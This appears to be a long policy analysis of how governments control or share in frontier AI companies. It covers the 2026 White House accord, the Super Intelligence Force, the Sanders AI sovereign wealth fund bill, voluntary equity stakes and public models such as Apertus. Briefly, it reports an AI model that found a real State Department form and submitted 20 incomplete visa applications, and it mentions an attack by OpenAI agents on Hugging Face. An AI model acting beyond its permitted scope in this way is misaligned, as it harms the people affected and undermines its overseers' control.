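On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment and the President's anger but no court penalty.

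Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a laboratory with standing access to its models and staff. The companies promised to accept them more than two weeks before the Accord, though people often associate the evaluators with the Accord. On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed such evaluators and committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had some in place by mid-November, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls them only "somewhat embedded". A company that hosts evaluators by invitation can limit what they report and end their access.

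Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to turn such promises into policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance as members and Emil Michael as one of three vice chairs. The officials who blacklisted Anthropic therefore help lead the body that oversees it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the companies. It must report within 120 days, by early February 2027.

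Its first test came within a week. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, while practising on a copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Clayton says his team immediately told the company to help those affected and patch their systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then said developers must disclose such incidents at once. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

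At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force adopted a charter and put Michael in charge of designing the reporting process. It also asked the President's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The charter lists a legal duty to report as something to examine, so companies have heard both that they must report and that the government is still considering whether to require it. In early November the Justice Department set up a separate task force. Novak writes in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* that it will pursue foreign actors and fraudsters who misuse American AI.

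### How the forecast has fared

Cheng and Katzke correctly predicted that the US government would leave the laboratories privately owned. Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November. Cheng and Katzke also predicted that the United States would not choose to slow frontier development without an agreement that included China, and Trump's opposition to binding rules is consistent with that prediction so far.

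They were less accurate about how the government would exercise control. They expected control to tighten gradually, but the administration undid the reporting order and the rule on exporting weights in 2025, then intervened abruptly in 2026. They also assumed that officials would use their powers to address threats to national security, but a federal judge found that officials had used one to punish a critic in the Anthropic case.

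### What control without title costs and achieves

The case for control without ownership is strongest when a state wants to stop something. Blocking Fable 5 required no purchase and no new agency. Excluding a supplier is just as cheap for the department that does it, but contractors who had built their work around Claude now face disruption and possible breaches of contract, costs that don't appear in the Pentagon's budget.

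The claim is much weaker where the state wants a company to do something. After months of negotiation, an ultimatum and two designations, the Pentagon still did not have a version of Claude without the two restrictions. Instead, it had committed to giving up a model its forces relied on. In March, according to the Washington Post, they were still using it to support the bombing of Iran. An owner could have ordered the restrictions removed, though some staff might have resigned rather than do it.

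Security is another gap. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in reducing such risks, considers it entirely possible that China is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, China may have fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. The theft is unproven, but a government that neither holds the weights nor sets binding rules for guarding them depends on the companies to guard them well. Congress could require better security without buying the companies, so the gap supports firmer law at least as much as it supports ownership.

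Control without ownership is therefore easy mainly when the government only needs to block something. It suits a government that fears misuse much better than one that wants a safer design, a particular military tool or a say in how fast development goes.

### The problem of accountability

Critics of informal control complain instead that it is hard to check. A state-owned laboratory would need a statute to create it, an annual budget and a board that keeps minutes. An official can telephone a chief executive without any of these, and the company may comply because it wants a contract or a licence. Voters then cannot tell whether a model was delayed for safety, for politics or as a favour to a rival. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Super Intelligence Force has no lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

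The record on incidents supports the critics. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that investigations of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face were voluntary and limited, and left important questions open. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. Congress may also find it harder to ask questions. A recent executive order requires contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about the software company Palantir. If the order covers AI developers with federal contracts, the administration will know what legislators are asking before the developers answer.

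But the complaint applies to some forms of control more than others. Because Hegseth acted under a statute, he had to produce written findings, which Anthropic could challenge in court. Lin relied on an internal memorandum showing that officials had raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. If officials had privately threatened to withhold contracts instead, she would have had no such record to review. Even the formal process offers limited protection, since the judges in Washington excused the Pentagon's procedural failures by reasoning that a proper process would not have changed its decision. Public ownership does not guarantee openness either, since the Atomic Energy Commission lied about its bomb tests.

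A government can make its control easier to check without buying shares by writing its powers into law. 80,000 Hours thinks there may be very large majorities in the new Congress for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and off switches. Trump could veto all of these, and an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Legislators could also attach such rules to bills that have to pass, which would make a veto more politically damaging for him.

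## Government shares in AI companies

A government can hold shares in AI companies to get the public part of their profits, which the power to block a release does not provide. During 2026, American politicians and executives proposed several ways for the government to acquire shares, ranging from a voluntary gift of 5 per cent to a compulsory transfer of half.

### What different shares carry

An ordinary share gives its holder a portion of any dividend and a vote at shareholders' meetings, while a non-voting share gives only the dividend. Founders of technology companies often keep a class of stock with ten votes a share, which lets them control the company even though they own less than half of it.

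Voting shares give a government limited power over a company. Shareholders elect the directors and approve a few large transactions, such as mergers, but the directors appoint the chief executive and decide whether to pay a dividend. A government that wants to influence ordinary decisions therefore needs seats on the board. Even then, a director normally owes a duty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so an official with a seat can't simply carry out a minister's instructions.

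A golden share lets a government veto certain company decisions, even if the share pays no dividends. The veto works only for decisions its drafters foresaw. The United States obtained a golden share in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, which now needs the President's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or shift production abroad. For an AI company, the veto might cover a foreign takeover, moving model weights overseas, or releasing a model above a set capability.

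Anthropic has used the same device privately. In 2023 it gave a special class of stock to a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. The stock gave the trust the right to elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors.

### The Sanders bill

The most ambitious plan is the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, whose text Senator Bernie Sanders released on 18 June 2026. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This threshold would cover companies far smaller than the "largest AI companies" Sanders speaks of. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), which is nearly $200 million a day. The obligation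 would also begin abruptly, so a robotics firm with sales of $201 million would owe half of its shares while one with $199 million would owe nothing.

Companies would pay the tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, which would then hold half of the 200. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The new shares would have to match the old ones class by class, so founders could not keep control by giving the government only stock with few votes.

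Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company would have to issue matching shares to the fund whenever it issued shares to anyone else, including staff who receive them as pay. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half of it already owned by the fund, sells $10 billion of new shares. The company is then worth $210 billion, and the fund's half has risen from $100 billion to $105 billion, although the fund put in none of the new money. The earlier private shareholders have lost that $5 billion. A company that needed a lot of capital would have good reason to borrow instead.

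Each company would also have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses. Google, for example, would have to split its models from its search engine. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) objects to this forced separation and to the ban on joint ventures with companies outside AI. The separated business also could not be "held by" an entity engaged in any other business. Depending on how a court read those words, Google might also have to give up its shares in Anthropic.

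A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. The President would choose its seven members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve for five years and could not own shares in the companies they oversaw.

With half the votes, the commission could block a resolution but not pass one if every private shareholder voted the other way. In practice, many small shareholders don't vote, so the commission would usually have a majority of the votes cast. Senator Bernie Sanders spoke of "equal representation" on each board, in a passage that Nathan Sanders and Schneier quote. The senator's bill goes further, since it would require the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allowed. Under the usual American method of voting,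 a majority of the votes cast can fill every seat.

These directors would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put those goals ahead of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The bill does not rank the goals, so a director could claim to be following the law by either approving or refusing mass layoffs meant to keep the company solvent.

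Another clause may prevent the commission from slowing AI down, which is one of Sanders's main purposes. The commission could not use its votes in competing companies in any way that had the effect of coordinating their competitive conduct. This rule is sensible, because the commission would own half of every competitor and could otherwise run them as a cartel. But if the commission slowed only one developer, the others would overtake that company. To slow AI down, it would need several developers to delay their models at about the same time, and a court might well consider that coordination.

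Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill in June as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It has not become law, and like the Sanders–Casar bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Sanders could reintroduce it in the new Democratic Congress. Because the bill imposes a tax, the Senate might pass part of it by a simple majority through the budget process, but the commission's powers over companies would probably need 60 votes. President Trump could veto either version.

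### Where $1,000 a person would come from

A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, puts the fund's value at $7 trillion, based on valuations at the time. The bill would let Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, less running costs. Before those costs, that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of the roughly 340 million Americans. If Congress paid all of it to individuals, none would be left for health care, housing and education, which the bill also lists.

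| | Value of the fund | 5 per cent of it | Per person | Dividends the companies would have to pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 | $700 billion |
| The same fund after valuations halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 | $350 billion |
| A 5 per cent stake in the same companies | $0.7 trillion | $35 billion | $103 | $700 billion |

In the first two rows, the total is twice the fund's payout because private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividend per share. Roll Call reports that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, although he acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable.

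Such dividends are far off, as Anthropic's finances show. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, so a 5 per cent dividend would cost the company $75 billion a year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and A News reports a net loss of $104 billion for the same period. Most of that loss came from changes in the value of financing agreements rather than from operations. But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, about $70 billion of it due within a year.

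Other companies in the fund could pay larger dividends. A half share worth $7 trillion implies companies worth $14 trillion, and Anthropic and OpenAI together account for less than $3 trillion. Much of the rest would have to be chipmakers and cloud businesses, some of which are very profitable. However, part of their profit comes from selling chips and computing time to AI developers, who pay with investors' money. If investors stopped funding the developers, these dividends would shrink too.

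The fund could instead sell shares. The bill only stops Congress from making a payment that requires a sale, so the commission could apparently still choose to sell, although Roll Call says the fund would not be allowed to. To raise $350 billion a year, the fund would have to sell more than four times as much stock annually as Anthropic sold in its public offering, one of the largest ever. Each sale would reduce the fund's voting power. The Treasury could also borrow the money and wait for dividends, but taxpayers would then be funding their own payments.

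If AI valuations halved, the payment would fall to about $515. It would fall quickly because the bill averages the fund's value over only one fiscal year. A crash halfway through the year would cut that year's payment to roughly $770 and the next year's to $515. Falls of this size are common after large share offerings. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the bank Truist of 32 of the biggest offerings, in which more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year of trading.

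Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any loss, and the fund would have paid nothing for its shares. But if Congress relied on the payments to run clinics and the payments fell, it would have to close clinics or find the money elsewhere. The payments make more sense as insurance for workers, since the shares would probably do best if AI replaced a lot of labour, which is when people would most need the money.

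### How the oil funds of Norway and Alaska differ

In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports an objection to Sanders's proposed fund from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders would reply that AI is a public resource too, but his fund would still work very differently from Norway's and Alaska's.

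Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests the country's petroleum revenue in shares of thousands of foreign companies, along with bonds and property. Norway has in effect exchanged a risky asset, oil, for small stakes in most of the world's large companies. The fund may not hold more than 10 per cent of the voting shares of any one listed company, which limits its possible loss on a single firm and keeps Norwegian officials from running foreign businesses. The government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return, which it estimates at about 3 per cent a year after inflation.

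Sanders's fund would hold half of every large company in a single industry. To follow Norway's rule, it would have to sell four-fifths of each holding. Selling would give it cash and a safer portfolio, but far less say over AI.

Alaska is the model for the payments to individuals. Sanders's bill lists its recent dividends as $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the Alaska fund at over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident. Sanders's fund would start with about $20,600 per American. Five per cent of Alaska's $120,000 would be $6,000, but Alaskans received only $1,000 in 2025 because their legislature spends most of the money it draws from the fund on state services. Congress could do the same, since the bill lets it divide the money between payments and programmes.

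Alaska also calculates its yearly draw from about five years of market values instead of one. Under that rule, Sanders's payment would fall only to about $930 in the first year after valuations halved. But a fund can smooth its payments only if it has cash or can sell assets, so the lack of dividends is a problem here too.

### The voluntary schemes

OpenAI promoted a public fund before Sanders did. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, cites a report that Sam Altman spoke directly with Trump in 2025 about giving the government shares. In April 2026 the company proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest both in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, so it would still gain if competition passed most of the profits to the adopters. OpenAI did not specify where the fund's first assets would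 come from.

In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting leading AI companies each contribute 5 per cent of their equity. OpenAI's share would be worth about $62 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was reportedly seeking in the autumn. If the government could draw 5 per cent of that stake's value in cash every year, each American would get about $9 a year.

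Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do with any shares the government received. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. The choice affects control as well as income. A fund would let the government vote the shares as a block, while the accounts would spread ownership among millions of children. The accounts would also do little for adults who lost their jobs to AI.

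In June executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea, and Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis called it a "head-scratcher". In July a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed the matter with the administration. When TIME later asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. No leading AI developer has announced an agreement to give the government shares. The United States also has no national fund to hold them, and DeHaven notes that an executive order cannot create one.

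Trump's model is the government's 2025 purchase of 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Thubron's figure of $11.1 billion includes grants Intel had already received. The government bought ordinary voting shares, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It therefore has an investor's income but little control over the company. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories. This gives Intel's other shareholders a reason to keep the factories, but it is a weaker safeguard than a government veto would be.

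India and Britain have linked shares to public support for smaller companies. The Indian government chose Sarvam AI in 2025 to build a national language model and gave it access to subsidised chips, and it may reportedly take a small stake in return. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* reports that on 11 November 2026 a British state fund and the state-owned British Business Bank joined private investors in a funding round for Fractile, a designer of AI chips. The round raised more than £500 million and valued Fractile at over £5 billion. A minority stake in a company of that size costs a government little, but it gives the public almost no claim on the profits of the leading American developers.

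### What Anthropic's share sale changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and its founders sold another 23 million. Together with $26 billion from private placements, these sales raised more than $107 billion.

A government can now buy part of Anthropic without asking the company. Five per cent would cost about $75 billion at the valuation WGCU gives. Buying at the market price does not transfer wealth to the public, because the government would exchange cash for shares of equal value and gain only if they later did well. Sanders's tax and Altman's proposed gift would give the public something it had not paid for.

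The listing also gives Anthropic's shares a daily market price. Sanders's bill would value a fund's holdings at the market price where there is one, and leave the Treasury to estimate the rest. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's fair value fell from up to $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion a month later. A change of that size would raise or lower the value of a half stake by more than $350 billion, about as much as Sanders wants to pay out in a year.

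Some ordinary savers now own a little of Anthropic through index funds, which buy every stock in a market index and hold many people's pensions. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds will buy up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year. The offering was only about 5.8 per cent of the company, so the funds would own less than 2 per cent. The seven founders together own about 10 per cent.

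Even this small public shareholding makes Sanders's tax harder to pass, because pension savers would be among the shareholders whose stakes in the company were halved. If the tax had already been in force, the rule on new share issues would have cost Anthropic's earlier private shareholders more than $50 billion when the company raised money in November. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in the private placement, and the bill's separation rule might force them to sell.

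### How large a share would be enough

The share of AI gains that the public needs to capture depends on what it wants to pay for. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) calculates this share for a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult, which equals 11 per cent of GDP and is much larger than Sanders's payment.

The model divides the economy into tasks. Machines can do 42 per cent of them, a share that never changes, and AI creates no new jobs. Better AI only makes the machines more productive at the tasks they can already do, which raises the income of whoever owns them. The government collects part of that income through taxes, shares or fees. The capability that AI must reach before the payment is affordable, as a multiple of today's productivity on those tasks, is

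γ* = C × (b / (Θ(1 − c)))^0.66

where b is the payment as a share of GDP, Θ is the share of AI income that the public captures, c is the share that goes on operating AI and complying with regulation, and C combines everything else. Nayebi sets c at 60 per cent in the main case. If the public captures 14.5 per cent, roughly the effective rate of American federal corporate tax, AI must become 5.6 times as productive. If it captures a third, the figure falls to 3.2. With full nationalization, the formula gives about 1.6. Nayebi concludes that governments should move from low to moderate capture and need not own the companies outright.

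The 14.5 per cent figure cannot be right. If the public captures 14.5 per cent of the 40 per cent left after costs, it receives 5.8 per cent of AI income. Even if all of GDP were AI income, that would pay for only about half of a transfer worth 11 per cent of GDP. The formula gives an answer only because it does not cap AI income at GDP. The one-third figure is possible, but only if AI income makes up about 83 per cent of GDP. With costs at 60 per cent, no amount of progress could make the transfer affordable unless the public captured at least 27.5 per cent of what is left.

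The correction strengthens Nayebi's argument for raising the public's share above today's level, but it gives no particular reason to choose one third. In the formula, doubling the public's share always cuts the required capability by about 37 per cent, whether the share starts at 10 per cent or 40. Nayebi says that one third is not "magically optimal", and that the model does not test whether investors would leave as the public's share rose.

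Sanders's $350 billion is a much smaller target, about 1 per cent of GDP. Under the same formula, it becomes affordable when productivity reaches about 1.2 times today's, even at the present rate of capture. On these assumptions, ordinary taxes could eventually fund $1,000 a person without any new public shareholding, though the model treats all of the revenue as available even though the government already spends much of it. Capture counts only money the public can spend, so a half stake in a company that pays no dividend would contribute nothing until the shares were sold.

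### The critics, and the case for taking income without votes

Sanders and Schneier think a public fund would give the government the wrong interests. If the fund held Nvidia shares and the company's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's managers would want it to sell chips as much as any private investor would. The government would have reason to loosen regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI where it does not belong. Sanders and Schneier suspect some AI billionaires accept the idea because they expect favourable policies to be worth more than the stock they give up.

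Sanders and Schneier's main evidence is Norway. They say that its fund's holdings in oil companies have not pushed those companies towards greener policies, and that the government's dependence on them has held back action on climate. The government does depend on oil, but mostly through direct ownership and tax rather than the fund, which does not invest in Norway. The state directly owns two-thirds of Equinor, the national oil company, and takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits in tax. A government that relies on taxes from an industry also wants that industry to prosper. Sanders and Schneier would rather tax the energy that data centres use, but that would give the Treasury an interest in data centres using more of it.

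Shares make the problem worse in one respect, because their price reflects the profits that investors expect for many years ahead. A strict new safety rule can cut a fund's value the day the government announces it, while tax receipts would decline slowly. DeHaven adds the familiar complaint that a government can't be neutral towards companies it both owns and regulates.

Other critics expect the companies to leave. The Center Square reports that analysts warn Sanders's plan would weaken American AI companies against their competitors and send work abroad. The bill would treat many companies that moved their headquarters abroad as if they had stayed, for example if they were still managed mainly from the United States. It could do much less about founders who start their next company in another country.

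Voting rights may also reduce a fund's income. Sanders's $7 trillion estimate uses the prices investors paid when they expected companies to pursue profit. If a commission with half the votes could put other goals first, investors would probably pay less, and the fund would be worth less from its first day. American Action Forum's *An end to AI competition* also points out that companies would have to pay the tax in new shares, so investors would lower their price further to account for dilution.

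This supports Samuel Hammond's preference for sharing the profits without taking over the companies. A government that wanted only income could accept non-voting shares, which would worry investors less, and own far less of each company. It would still have a financial interest in AI profits, but a weaker one. A safety rule that wiped $1 trillion off the value of AI companies would cost Sanders's fund $500 billion and a fund with 5 per cent stakes $50 billion. If the fund also held shares in banks, hospitals and other businesses, as Norway's does, it would lose money whenever an AI company harmed them, so its managers would have some financial reason to want AI to be safe.

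Hammond's approach relies on regulation to control the companies. Sanders and Schneier would add an AI model that public institutions develop and run, so that private companies have to match it.

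## AI systems built and run by public bodies

A government can enter the AI industry by building its own system, without buying shares in a company or taking one over. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "public AI" for models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern, and that anyone can use. Private developers keep their models and customers but must compete with a supplier that doesn't need to make a profit.

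### What supporters want the state to build

Vincent and colleagues leave open what form public AI should take. A government might offer a chatbot alongside private ones, set up a national AI agency similar to a health service, or fund something like a library, where people could use many models and get help with them. The library could offer models made by others, so public AI need not involve training one. Vincent and colleagues also expect that officials would become better regulators by running a model, because they would learn things they could not learn from supervising companies.

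*On the Need for an AI Public Option*, a 2023 Schneier on Security essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, more specifically proposes an American government programme to develop models for anyone to build on. The government would decide how to train the models and who may use them, and would leave chips, data centres and most applications to companies. Schneier and Sanders reject licensing a private model, though it would be cheaper, because a buyer can't see how the developer trained it or control how it works. The Pentagon had this problem with Claude, which it could get only with Anthropic's two restrictions.

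In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper, Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the government should own data centres as well, and employ people who can build models. They worry that a government that rents everything is vulnerable to the decisions of a few suppliers. They cite Elon Musk, who withheld his company's satellite service from a Ukrainian attack.

They would combine public systems with rules from the American regulation of utilities. Railroads, for instance, could not own coal companies, because they could then overcharge rival coal producers for transport. Similar rules could separate chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers from one another, and require each to serve all customers on equal terms. This would help a public developer that rented its computers, since a cloud company with its own model would otherwise have a reason to overcharge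 it. Schneier and Sanders's plan would cost less and could start sooner, but it would depend more on such rules.

### How a public option could discipline private companies

Schneier's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (Schneier on Security) says that public models could offer a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match or beat. How much pressure this puts on companies depends on how good the public models are.

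Suppose a city pays a company $10,000 a year for a model that translates documents. A public model would cost only $4,000, but its weaker translations would need 100 more hours of correction at $50 an hour, for a total of $9,000. The city will switch unless the company cuts its price to about $9,000. If the public model were worse and needed 200 hours of correction, its full cost would be $14,000, and the company could raise its price to almost that much before the city left. A public option therefore limits the private price to its own price plus the cost of its shortcomings, but it sets no limit for tasks that the public model can't do.

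Vincent and colleagues accept this condition. They think the biggest danger for public AI may be that it can't compete with private systems and becomes irrelevant. Schneier and Sanders are less worried. They concede that political constraints and a lack of competition might make a public model worse and slower to improve, but think broader access would make up for this. That may be true for people who would otherwise have no access, but many people can already use private chatbots for free and have little reason to choose a worse one.

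Sitaraman and Pascal point out that a public system could put pressure on companies even if only the government used it. An agency that can do a job itself can reject an expensive contract. For this purpose the system only has to be good enough for the government's own work.

A public developer can publish its training data and methods, which private companies rarely do. If a company says it can't build a useful model while honouring website owners' requests to keep their material out of training data, a regulator can point to a public model built that way, though the company can reply by pointing out how far that model lags behind private ones.

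A public model can be a useful fallback even if it is much worse than the commercial models it would replace. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies can withdraw free or open models whenever they like. It cites reports that Llama 4 would be the last of Meta's open Llama models, and Alibaba's decision in April 2026 to end free access to its coding tool Qwen Code. The evidence from Meta is weaker now, because the company published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

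If a company stops publishing its models, people keep the copies they already have. A public body could keep running an old Llama model on its own computers, but it would have no newer version to replace it with. That risk is the best reason for a public body to train its own models instead of only hosting other people's.

A fallback for routine work need not be expensive. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, a 2026 paper on practical experiments, concludes that public bodies can run AI-based services on their own premises within modest budgets. This does not show that a public body could cheaply replace a frontier model.

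### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is the most complete public model so far. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. The developers published the weights, training data, code and methods.

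The technical report *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. It says 4,096 chips could realistically do this in about 90 days, using 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. According to Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company that helps fund the project, CSCS committed more than 10 million chip-hours to Apertus and related models. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that computing time would be worth about $30 million, not counting salaries.

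Public ownership did not make the project fully independent. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), says Switzerland was fortunate to have bought its Nvidia chips before the US government restricted their export. A report by engineers on the project, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), calls technical support from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE "instrumental" to its success.

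Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also interpret images and audio. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the smaller model, before its final training for conversation, with others of about its size. On six tests of general language understanding it averaged 66.6 per cent, against 68.6 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 69.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. It was much further behind Qwen3.5 on questions that need common sense, scoring 62.3 per cent against 83.6. On these tests, the public model was slightly behind Llama 3.1, a private model released two years earlier, in July 2024. After its final training, however, the smaller Apertus model followed instructions better than every model Xu and colleagues compared it with.

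In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reports that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times and has at least 70 uses outside the project. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, including personal papers that its migration office handles in several languages. But the larger Apertus model remains well behind open models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, had not yet used Apertus for clients because its answers did not follow their sources closely enough.

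An engineer at Artificialy, which builds products on Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, is more optimistic in an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m. He says fully open models are a few months behind models whose developers publish only the weights, which are themselves a few months behind the best closed models. But he is describing fully open models as a group, and Apertus may be behind the best of them.

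Apertus can therefore serve as a fallback for translation and some office work, and organisations can use it for sensitive documents that they would rather not send to an American company. It puts little pressure on the price of the best coding models, and its developers have not promised lower prices. Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026).

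Publishing a model's weights also doesn't help people who lack a computer powerful enough to run it. A nonprofit service partly solves this problem, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says anyone can use the smaller model there without logging in. But the service depends on donated computing time, and its donors could withdraw just as a company could.

### Public computing in the United States and Europe

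The American and European programmes mostly provide computers instead of a finished public model. In January 2023 a task force created by Congress recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers computing power and data. The government began with a small pilot in 2024. Sitaraman and Pascal object that the pilot relies on the dominant AI companies for computing power, even though the project is meant to reduce dependence on them. They make a similar complaint about a Department of Energy plan to develop AI for science and security, for which President Biden requested $455 million.

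California's CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, is at an earlier stage. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, included no money for chips. It required a consortium to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature provided funding.

In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools publicly owned supercomputers from its member states. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a 2024 amendment let EuroHPC set up AI Factories, which offer this capacity to European users for training AI. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans to raise €20 billion, in partnership with private investors, for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

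A start-up that trains a model on a public computer can normally keep it, so public computers do not necessarily produce public models. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, plans to publish its models and has more than 10 million chip-hours on four public machines. Tan and colleagues, who favour public AI and in several cases work for organisations that promote it, still call its models "unremarkable" beside private ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. They say earlier European projects divided the available compute among models for particular languages, so no project had enough to train a frontier model.

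Private investment is much larger. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, or roughly $2 billion a day. The table also includes Current AI, an international partnership that is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to private AI, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

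| Programme | Sum | Time in which the four companies would spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time for Apertus and related models, at $3 a chip-hour | $30 million | 22 minutes |
| Department of Energy plan, as requested | $455 million | 5½ hours |
| Current AI, as sought over five years | $2.5 billion | 30 hours |
| NAIRR, as recommended over six years | $2.6 billion | 31 hours |
| EU gigafactories, as planned | €20 billion (about $23 billion) | 12 days |

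The comparison exaggerates the gap, since the four companies' spending also pays for search engines, online shopping and cloud services for millions of customers, while a public developer needs only one good model. But Apertus shows what a developer can build with about $30 million of computing time, and its developers have to keep paying for new versions as private models improve.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority as a test

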